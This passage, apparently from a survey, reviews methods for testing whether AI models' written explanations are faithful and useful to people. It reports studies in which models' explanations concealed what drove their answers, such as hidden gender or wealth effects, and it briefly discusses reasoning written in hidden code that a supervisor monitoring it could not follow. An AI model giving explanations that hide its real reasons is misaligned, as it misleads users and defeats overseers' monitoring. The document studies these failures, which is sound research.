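In this counterfactual test, the evaluator tries inserting words or short phrases into the input until one changes the model's output. The model then explains its new output, and the explanation fails if it contains none of the inserted words. In one case, a model had to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" followed from a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument. It answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither implied nor contradicted the sentence. When the evaluator changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", failed the test because it did not mention "blue".

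Atanasova and colleagues tested several versions of T5 that they had trained on human explanations. For one version, they could change the output on 67.31% of natural language inference items by inserting text, and the explanation omitted the inserted text in 55.03% of those cases. The test therefore caught an unfaithful explanation on 37.04% of all items. The highest such rate on any dataset was 59.04%, for commonsense questions. These figures don't estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful in general, because trying more insertions would probably catch more failures and the test only examines explanations of altered inputs.

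A model can pass every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out. They argued that a faithful explanation should mention words that matter more often than words that do not. Their correlational version of the test measures the impact of each insertion by the total change in the model's probabilities,

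impact = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of label y before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation between this impact and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. For example, adding "joyous" before "horses" raised the probability that a text contradicted "The horses are scrawny" from 23.6% to 94.4%, an impact of 0.70. The model duly explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

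The two versions of the test can produce opposite results, as they did for the language model Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them.

| Dataset | Output changed but explanation omitted the word (lower is better) | Correlation of impact and mention (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI (natural language inference) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
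| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

Explanations on ECQA omitted the fewest decisive words, but mainly because they were long and repeated much of the question, including words that had made no difference.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), which extended the work to 75 models, found that correlation depends on how often insertions change the output, even when the explanations are equally informative. Suppose that explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change the output and 20% of those that do not. If half of all insertions change the output, the correlation between change and mention is 0.60. If one in ten does, it falls to 0.41, and if one in a hundred does, to 0.15. The paper's alternative, F-AUROC, treats a mention as a prediction that the inserted word changed the output. The evaluator asks the model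 for both concise and comprehensive explanations, plots the share of output-changing insertions mentioned against the share of other insertions mentioned, and takes the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect. The explanations in the example score 0.80 however rarely insertions change the output.

All of these versions check only whether the explanation contains the word itself. An explanation that used a synonym would fail, and one that mentioned the word but called it irrelevant ("The horses are joyous, but that is irrelevant") would pass. A model's prediction can also depend on words that no reader would suspect. In one of the 2025 examples, a man was sweeping the ground near a building, and the task was to judge whether he was outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" changed the model's prediction from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment",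 but the explanation did not mention that word.

### Changing a concept

Written explanations usually give reasons such as "her experience" or "the patient's symptoms", which may correspond to several words in the input or to none. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore change whole concepts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time and still never cited gender.

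To measure such mismatches, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. Each concept C then gets two numbers:

causal effect = average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the changed and original questions

explanation-implied effect = share of the model's explanations that cite C as a reason

Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. One question described a low-income man asking for help with measurements at a bake sale while a rich man checked the oven, and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined.

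| Concept | Causal effect on GPT-4o | Share of explanations citing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations cited the question's ambiguity, yet when the question left out the men's wealth, the model often named the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people by social group, and that its explanations concealed this. The correlation for the three concepts is −0.50, but three points are too few for a reliable estimate. Matton and colleagues therefore pool information across questions, which gives −0.34, with a 90% credible interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

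On 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and the kind of failure may matter more than the score. Although GPT-3.5 scored highest on the first set, its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the effect of safety training. An employer would probably consider the hidden bias worse.

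### Altering the explanation itself

Atanasova and colleagues' second test, input reconstruction, is a counterpart of sufficiency. It builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same output. Many explanations in e-SNLI follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so a program can extract X and Y as the new input. In one example, the model's original output was "neutral", with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model output "entailment", so the stated reason did not support its original answer. The explanation had left out another claim in the original sentence, that the people were about to enter their workplace.

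The researchers could reconstruct inputs for only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI items, and about a fifth of those explanations failed. On ComVE, where the explanation replaces one of the two sentences, 23% to 40% failed. They found no way to run the test on their third dataset. Language models remove the need for templates. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) prompts a model to answer a question from the explanation alone, with "unknown" as an option. A model then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and the question is asked again with the edited text. If the answer changes to match the edit, the explanation contains enough to determine the answer, but this does not establish that the model relied on the same reasons when it had the original input.

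If the explanation is a chain of thought, the evaluator can test more directly whether the model's answer relies on it by editing or deleting some steps and letting the model continue. Suppose a model works out a bill by writing "12 + 7 = 19" and then answers 19. If the evaluator changes the line to "12 + 7 = 21" and the model still answers 19, its answer did not depend on that line.

### Precision and generality

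The tests so far check whether an explanation cites the right things, but people also use explanations to predict what a model will do in other cases. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", its user will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests such predictions with a form of counterfactual simulation for written explanations.

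The model first answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write related questions, ten per explanation in the main experiment. For each one, human annotators judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply a particular answer. They may use common sense, for instance that pigs are omnivores, but the explanation takes priority where it is relevant. If it implies no answer, the evaluator discards the question. Finally, the model answers the remaining questions, which form the set C*, and the evaluator calculates:

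precision = share of questions in C* on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives those answers for five of the six, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. If pairs of questions in C* share 30% of their words on average, generality is 0.70. An explanation about what Muslims eat would normally have lower generality than one about what humans eat, because the questions it applies to are more alike. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated, so an explanation that applies widely does not necessarily predict the model's answers reliably.

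GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A reader would conclude that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Chen and colleagues measured precision, the percentage of predictions readers make from an explanation that match the model's actual answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. To check that this measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced models to justify answers the models had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

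Annotators' plausibility ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012). Different annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise cannot fully explain the lack of correlation with precision. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models' behaviour easier to predict.

Precision doesn't include a comparison with predictions made without the explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. If the related questions were about equally hard, predictions based on task knowledge alone would have had an accuracy not far below the average precision of 79.8%.

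### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add the missing comparison. They also wanted a test that would keep working as models improve. A popular earlier test added a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint's influence. They note in a blog post about the paper that newer models often ignore such hints, so the test has nothing to detect, and that Anthropic dropped it for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

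The new test is counterfactual simulation by a simulator model, which Mayne and colleagues call the predictor, first without the explanation and then with it. The Normalized Simulatability Gain divides the ordinary simulatability gain by the largest gain possible. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An increase in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79 gives 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

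Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, all current in January 2026, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets contained records, such as those of heart patients or employees, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Some of the results, averaged over five predictors, are below.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
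| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A gain of 100% was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have reached only 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B.

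To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, NSG was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations. In the GPT-5 family, for instance, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

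The advantage is consistent but small, since explanations from other models delivered about nine-tenths of the gain. Some of that shared benefit may be legitimate, because models that give the same answer often have similar reasons. Some of it comes from reducing the predictors' tendency to predict changes that did not occur. When the explained model's answer had stayed the same, predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. The predictors that were most accurate without explanations benefited least. NSG is about 23% with Gemini 3 Flash as predictor and 34% with Qwen 3 32B, so results from different predictors are not directly comparable, even after normalisation.

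Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it swerved and killed the men. The term "highly misleading" may be too strong for some of the other cases, because an explanation can meet the definition even if every predictor would have been wrong without it.

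The averages also hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate.

### People and model judges

Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, and explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The study covered 700 follow-up questions, so the improvement amounts to about 14 more correct predictions. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a two-point rise between separate groups would take about 9,200 answers per condition. Even with the same people in both conditions, 700 questions are too few to distinguish a small benefit from none.

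Model judges appeared to benefit far more than people. Averaged over three explained models, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may have come from judges being more willing to answer. A judge could decline to predict if it decided it had too little information, and on one set of yes-or-no questions the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations, worse than guessing. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators were judging what an explanation implied, a narrower task than predicting a model by any means available. Simulators can also bypass explanations, as the previous section described. A large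 gain for a model judge is therefore weak evidence of a gain for people.

The participants' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used the eligibility criterion to predict the answer to whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to assume, wrongly, that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The participant's first guess, made without the explanation, had been right.

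### Explanations of longer outputs

A reader's prediction of a model's answer is easy to check when the question is yes-or-no, but harder to check when the model writes a summary. If a model explains that it includes named people and places in its summaries, a reader could follow that rule and write a reasonable summary of a new article that shares few sentences with the model's. Chen and colleagues suggested showing the reader the model's real summary among fakes that break the rule, and asking which is real.

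Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested whether users could infer information that would appear in a model's output for a new input. A language model split each explanation into small units for the test. Users made some correct inferences about both news-style summarisation and medical suggestions, but were more accurate for summarisation. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task, because a summary follows a general approach that an explanation can describe, while medical advice depends on many facts stored in the model. Some of the gap may also come from the measurement, which worked less well on medical suggestions because the splitting step often missed or misclassified key information.

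### Choosing the changed inputs

The result of any test that changes the input depends on which changes the evaluator makes. If the changes are too small, the test may miss how factors combine. Suppose a lending model refuses applicants who have both low income and high debt. Changing one factor at a time shows that each matters for such an applicant, but not what the model does when both change. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues object to tests that vary a single concept.

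Changing an input can also produce nonsense, as when inserting a random word turned a person in front of a brick wall into "a takeout person". Siegel and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping only the 20% of insertions that a language model judged most sensible. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead has GPT write 20 insertions for each input. A subtler problem arises when concepts are linked, because changing them can create an impossible case, and a model's response to that is poor evidence of how it treats real ones. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to cancer records, for example, they got a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40.

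If the changed input is too far from the original, the test starts to measure outside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill. A wrong prediction would count against an accurate explanation.

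Mayne and colleagues avoid invented inputs by pairing each record with real ones that differ in at most two features. In a separate experiment, NSG fell as they allowed more features to differ, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many features could differ. Their procedure also skips records with fewer than ten close neighbours, which probably excludes unusual patients and applicants, for whom an explanation may matter most. For text, where such records weren't available, they had a language model write realistic changes to the social-bias questions that Matton and colleagues used. NSG there was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets, though the subject matter differed as well as the method.

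Studies may disagree about whether larger models are more faithful partly because they use different inputs. Siegel and colleagues inserted single words and found that larger models were more faithful. Matton and colleagues changed concepts and found that GPT-3.5 scored higher than two more advanced models. With real records, NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Chen and colleagues advise developers and users to decide which changes to the input they care about. A hospital, for example, could draw its test pairs from its own patients, including rare cases, and report the results for the rare cases separately.

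### Whether the explanation must have caused the answer

Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to describe how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the explanation. Only an explanation written before the answer can be causally faithful, because the model cannot have used a later one to reach its answer.

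One argument for requiring causal faithfulness is that a model is more likely to describe its reasons accurately if it has to use the description. The simulation results offer little support for this. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and explanations written afterwards, and Hong and Roth found no clear difference in how much their model judges gained from each. Among the Qwen models, the explanations addressed to users had a higher NSG than the reasoning that preceded them, perhaps because the reasoning was more than five times as long and its useful parts were harder to find.

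Even when a model's answer depends on its written steps, those steps may not be informative. Siegel and colleagues note that a model could rely on them while using words in ways that people do not, either because its usage has drifted or because it is writing in a hidden code. An evaluator who edited the steps would see the answer change but still not know what they meant. In their blog post, Mayne and colleagues add that fewer explanations will be causal as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down, so a standard that required causality would apply to fewer of them.

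Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based on inputs and outputs are too weak to measure faithfulness at all. Because these tests ignore a model's inner workings, they only check whether the model is consistent with itself. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input changes the output, the evaluator has learned something true about how the model decides, and can check the explanation against it. This is a good defence of the tests as a measure of which inputs matter, but an explanation could list those inputs correctly, describe a calculation the model never performed, and still pass.

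The answer therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A patient who wants to know whether a different test result would have changed a diagnosis needs an accurate account of what the model responds to, whether the model wrote it before or after the diagnosis. A supervisor who reads a model's reasoning to stop harmful actions needs those actions to depend on the written reasoning. Otherwise, the model could carry out a harmful plan that the supervisor never sees.

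## Testing whether an explanation conveys knowledge of the task

Tests of task knowledge score people's answers against the correct ones, f, instead of the model's, g. They can measure whether people make better decisions while the explanation is on screen, or whether they later answer new cases better without help. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, just as many drivers who get home by following spoken directions could not repeat the route without them.

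### Designs for assisted decisions and for learning

An experiment on assisted decisions needs three groups: people who work alone, people who see the model's answer, and people who see the answer with its explanation. Suppose that doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with the model's answer, and 81% with the answer and an explanation. The explanation added one percentage point, but without the group that saw only the answer, an evaluator might attribute the full 11-point improvement to it.

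The evaluator can also show the same people the information in stages, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. This needs fewer participants, but people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

To test whether people have learned the task, the evaluator lets them practise with explanations and then gives them new questions without the model or its explanations. As in tests of simulatability, the comparison group must study the same examples with the same feedback. The evaluator should do some of the testing days later, because people may soon forget what they could do right after practice.

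Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol of this kind for tools that help people check factual claims. Some participants see the tool's verdict and explanation at once, while others see evidence and make their own judgement before the same verdict and explanation appear. Two further groups practise without AI or do something unrelated. After 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without the tool. The protocol produces two numbers:

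transfer effect = delayed accuracy after practice with the tool − delayed accuracy after a comparison activity

tool-removal cost = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it, both soon after practice

In Trattner's invented example, people score 70% on the delayed test after practising with the tool, 70% after practising without AI, and 60% after no practice. The transfer effect is 0 points compared with ordinary practice and 10 compared with none. If scores fall by 20 points when the tool is removed, the tool greatly improves decisions while people have it, but they learn no more than they would by practising without AI. Both of Trattner's AI groups see explanations, so a study of what explanations add would also need a group that practises with only the tool's verdict.

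Practising with help can leave people less able to do a task unaided. Trattner cites a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI help raised students' scores during practice but lowered their later unaided scores, compared with students who had no AI. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this decline.

### Decisions with the explanation in view

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Neither people nor the model was very good at this, and they often disagreed, so there was room for an explanation to help. The model had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of the photographs and less accurate on the other half.

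Some participants saw the model's estimate with an attribution map that coloured the important pixels. The accurate maps came from applying integrated gradients to the model. The spurious maps explained a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age. The random maps marked patches near the edge of the picture. The same model produced every estimate, so only the quality of the explanation varied.

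| Information shown | Average error in years | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Estimate | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Estimate and accurate map | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Estimate and spurious map | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |
| Estimate from an AI teammate called Pat | 8.0 | 7.6 to 8.5 |

An estimate with an accurate map reduced the error by two years compared with guessing alone, and by 0.4 years compared with the estimate alone. The 0.4-year reduction was not significant, and giving the model a name and a face did just as well. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so a large benefit is unlikely, but it could have missed a benefit of half a year.

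Faulty maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model's age estimates, even when the estimates were poor. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the accurate ones. One person who saw spurious maps called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another, who saw random maps, noticed that the model was bad at finding the face but accepted its estimates because the ages sounded mostly right. People can judge for themselves whether an age suits a face, so they had little need for the maps.

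Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether people and a model together could outperform either alone. They used models about as accurate as their participants, on two sets of reviews and on questions from a law-school admission test. The teams outperformed both, but adding explanations gave no further improvement over showing only the model's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was correct. In the earlier notation, the explanations did not improve people's knowledge of z, the model's errors.

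One reason may be that the explanations contained little that people did not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, one on judging the sentiment of texts and one on detecting deceptive texts, by estimating how well an ideal decision-maker could do with different combinations of information. In the sentiment task, adding the explanations to people's own judgements barely improved the best achievable result. In the deception task, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's actual decisions. This fits the earlier distinction between emulation tasks, such as judging sentiment, and discovery tasks, such as detecting deception. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, and then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

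Joshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about written explanations, which they judged by whether people corrected a wrong answer after reading one. They found the usefulness of existing explanations far from satisfactory. A model's accuracy was not a good predictor of whether its explanations would help, and neither was their similarity to human-written ones. Concise explanations and those that offered new information tended to help more. Whether an explanation helped people answer similar questions they had not yet seen was a better predictor. The study's main measure can count an explanation as useful even if it simply states the right answer. Testing people on similar questions reduces this problem because they have to apply something from the explanation to a new case.

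Information about when a model is reliable may help more than reasons for a particular answer. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants classified 78.0% of items correctly without an AI helper and 79.0% when shown its decisions. They reached 82.5% when one kind of information about the helper's reliability was added, and 81.5% with another kind. Both results were significantly better than the result without a helper, but the result with decisions alone was not. This does not establish that adding the information was significantly better than showing decisions alone, the comparison that would isolate the information's effect.

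### Hundreds of experiments pooled

The most recent meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026), covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers made small checks. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

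The gain over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, the baseline was people without AI, not people who saw only the AI's answer, which weakens the evidence that the explanations helped. The studies with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks or in the strength of the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. A generative model's explanation also often contains facts about the problem, which can help people decide even if the explanation poorly describes how the model reached its answer.

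An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, published in 2024, covered 74 studies of mostly non-generative AI and found that explanations did not help human–AI combinations outperform the better partner. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Only 10 of the studies had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With both explanations and this feedback, the combination tended to outperform the better partner, by 0.30 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better partner by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

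A plausible reading is that people have to see how cases turn out before they can tell which explanations accompany wrong answers. However, the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

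### Learning to classify pictures

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attribution maps help people learn. Crowdworkers classified 20 pictures, seeing the correct label after each one, and then classified 20 more without help. For some workers, the feedback also included a map of the regions that a neural network associated with the correct label. About 40 people took part in each condition.

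| Pictures, chosen at random | Correct labels only | Correct labels and maps | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five species of butterfly | 65.20% | 67.31% | 2.1 |
| Retinas, healthy or with one of two conditions | 51.05% | 62.58% | 11.5 |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.05% | 58.90% | 11.9 |

Each percentage comes from about 800 test answers. By the formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 51.05% to 62.58% takes fewer than 300 independent answers per condition. The gains for retinas and characters are therefore probably real, even after allowing for differences between people. Detecting the rise for butterflies would take about 7,900 independent answers per condition.

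Mac Aodha and colleagues also tested a teaching method that both chooses the pictures and adds maps. It raised accuracy on retinas to 72.38%, but on the characters people scored only 46.35%, slightly below those who had random pictures and no maps. The likely cause is an unusual fourth example that misled most learners. The comparison that used random pictures is therefore the better test of the maps themselves. But no group saw random or misplaced maps, so part of the benefit may come from highlighting of any kind that draws attention to the object.

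Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, taught people to tell similar bird species apart. Their method takes a photograph of each species and searches for a small region of the first photograph that, if replaced by a region from the second, would push a classifier towards the second species. If the regions are the two beaks, a learner can infer that the beak distinguishes the species. Each session covered two species, with nine training questions and five test questions. Learners saw an explanation only after a wrong answer in training, and had no help in the test.

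Average test accuracy was 71.09% for people who were told only that they were wrong, 74.29% for those who also saw Grad-CAM maps, and 78.77% for those who saw the counterfactual explanations. This ordering is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Researchers normally require 95% confidence, but the advantage of counterfactual explanations was significant only at the 87% level compared with no explanation and at 51% compared with Grad-CAM. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, gave about 800 test answers, or about 270 per condition if divided evenly. Distinguishing 71.09% from 78.77% takes about 500 independent answers per condition. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning also scored higher with counterfactual explanations (72.4%) than without explanations (61.7%), but that sample is even smaller.

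The counterfactual feedback also used a photograph of the other species in a similar pose. Some of the benefit could come from comparing two well-matched birds, which a teacher could arrange without a classifier. Adding a group that saw the same pairs of photographs without highlighting would separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of the highlighting.

### Withholding the recommendation

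In those experiments, learners had to answer before they saw an explanation, but many AI tools show a recommendation and its explanation together, before the person has done any thinking. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, compared ways of giving such help. They asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up once before any help, once with help, and once afterwards without help.

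If a is a person's accuracy before help and b their accuracy on a later question, the score is

change = (b − a) / (1 − a) if b > a, and (b − a) / a if b < a,

with no change scoring 0. Going from 50% to 75% therefore scores 0.5, half of the possible improvement. Every participant also answered some questions without AI help, and afterwards learned either just whether they were right or that plus a short explanation. The next table gives the average change for each of three experiments.

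| AI help | Participants | While helped | Afterwards | Afterwards, told only right or wrong | Afterwards, also given an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate choices, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than being told whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who had to work out which meal the explanation favoured thought about it more deeply. They had expected answering first to have the same effect, but participants who did so may have simply accepted or rejected the recommendation when it arrived. Similarly, in an earlier study of navigation aids, people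 who saw their position on a map without turn arrows found their way as well as those who had arrows, and learned more about the route.

The three kinds of help come from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to one of them. Paid crowdworkers made up 34 of the 251 participants in the first experiment and 185 of the 221 in the third. This difference probably does not explain the result, because a replication of the third experiment with only volunteers supported the same conclusions. The screen design is harder to rule out as a cause, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended meal when there was one, which may have affected how carefully people read.

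The learning test came within minutes, so it provides little evidence of what people would remember a week later. The simulated AI was also always right, and people who rely on explanations from a fallible model might learn its errors just as thoroughly. The explanation-only design did not benefit everyone equally. People who enjoy demanding mental work scored 0.388 afterwards, compared with 0.255 for the rest.

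Besides withholding the recommendation, another way to encourage learning may be to explain why one option is better than another. Trattner cites an experiment with exercise recommendations in which these contrastive explanations improved people's immediate unaided performance more than one-sided explanations did.

### Learning from models that know more

A model that outperforms people at a task could in principle teach them something new. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, using a program that learns readable rules from examples. They measured how comprehensible such rules are by how accurately people handled new cases after studying the rules and some examples. The rules described merge sort, a method that orders a list by repeatedly combining shorter ordered lists. Participants with no programming background did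 better if they learned to merge lists before learning to sort them. Those who also saw the rules adapted their strategies and performed better.

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, rules for a simple game helped people in some cases and harmed them in others. Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the rules and the mental effort needed to apply them. So people can learn poorly even from a correct rule. But f and g don't conflict in a correct sorting program, so anyone who learns to imitate the program has also learned the task.

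In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. The researchers searched for patterns in its internal activity, kept those that another AI could learn and that were missing from a collection of human games, and selected chess positions in which each pattern mattered. Four grandmasters solved a set of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then solved new positions based on the same patterns.

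| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw 12 or 16 positions per stage, so the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more position after studying. The study had no comparison group, and the positions in the final stage differed from those in the first, so they may have been easier. Practice alone on unusual positions could also have helped. A stronger design would randomly assign positions to the stages before and after studying, and give some players the same positions with ordinary commentary.

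A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so strictly speaking the test measured how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero (g). Its moves are probably the best available guide to good chess, but a different move may be equally good. In the final stage, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement more. Checking each chosen move with an independent chess program would show whether the grandmasters' play had improved or only become more like AlphaZero's.

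The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the ideas. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the same square. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained why it worked.

### Why intuition may be necessary

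Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the model gives people without relevant intuitions no information about the correct answer beyond the model's output. This may be why explanations often fail to improve decisions.

Let x be a new input, y = f(x) its correct label, and e an explanation computed from g and x alone. The proof assumes that g(x) is the best prediction the model can make, so the model has no unused information that would improve it. Once x and g are fixed, e cannot carry any further information about y:

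P(y | x, g, e) = P(y | x, g).

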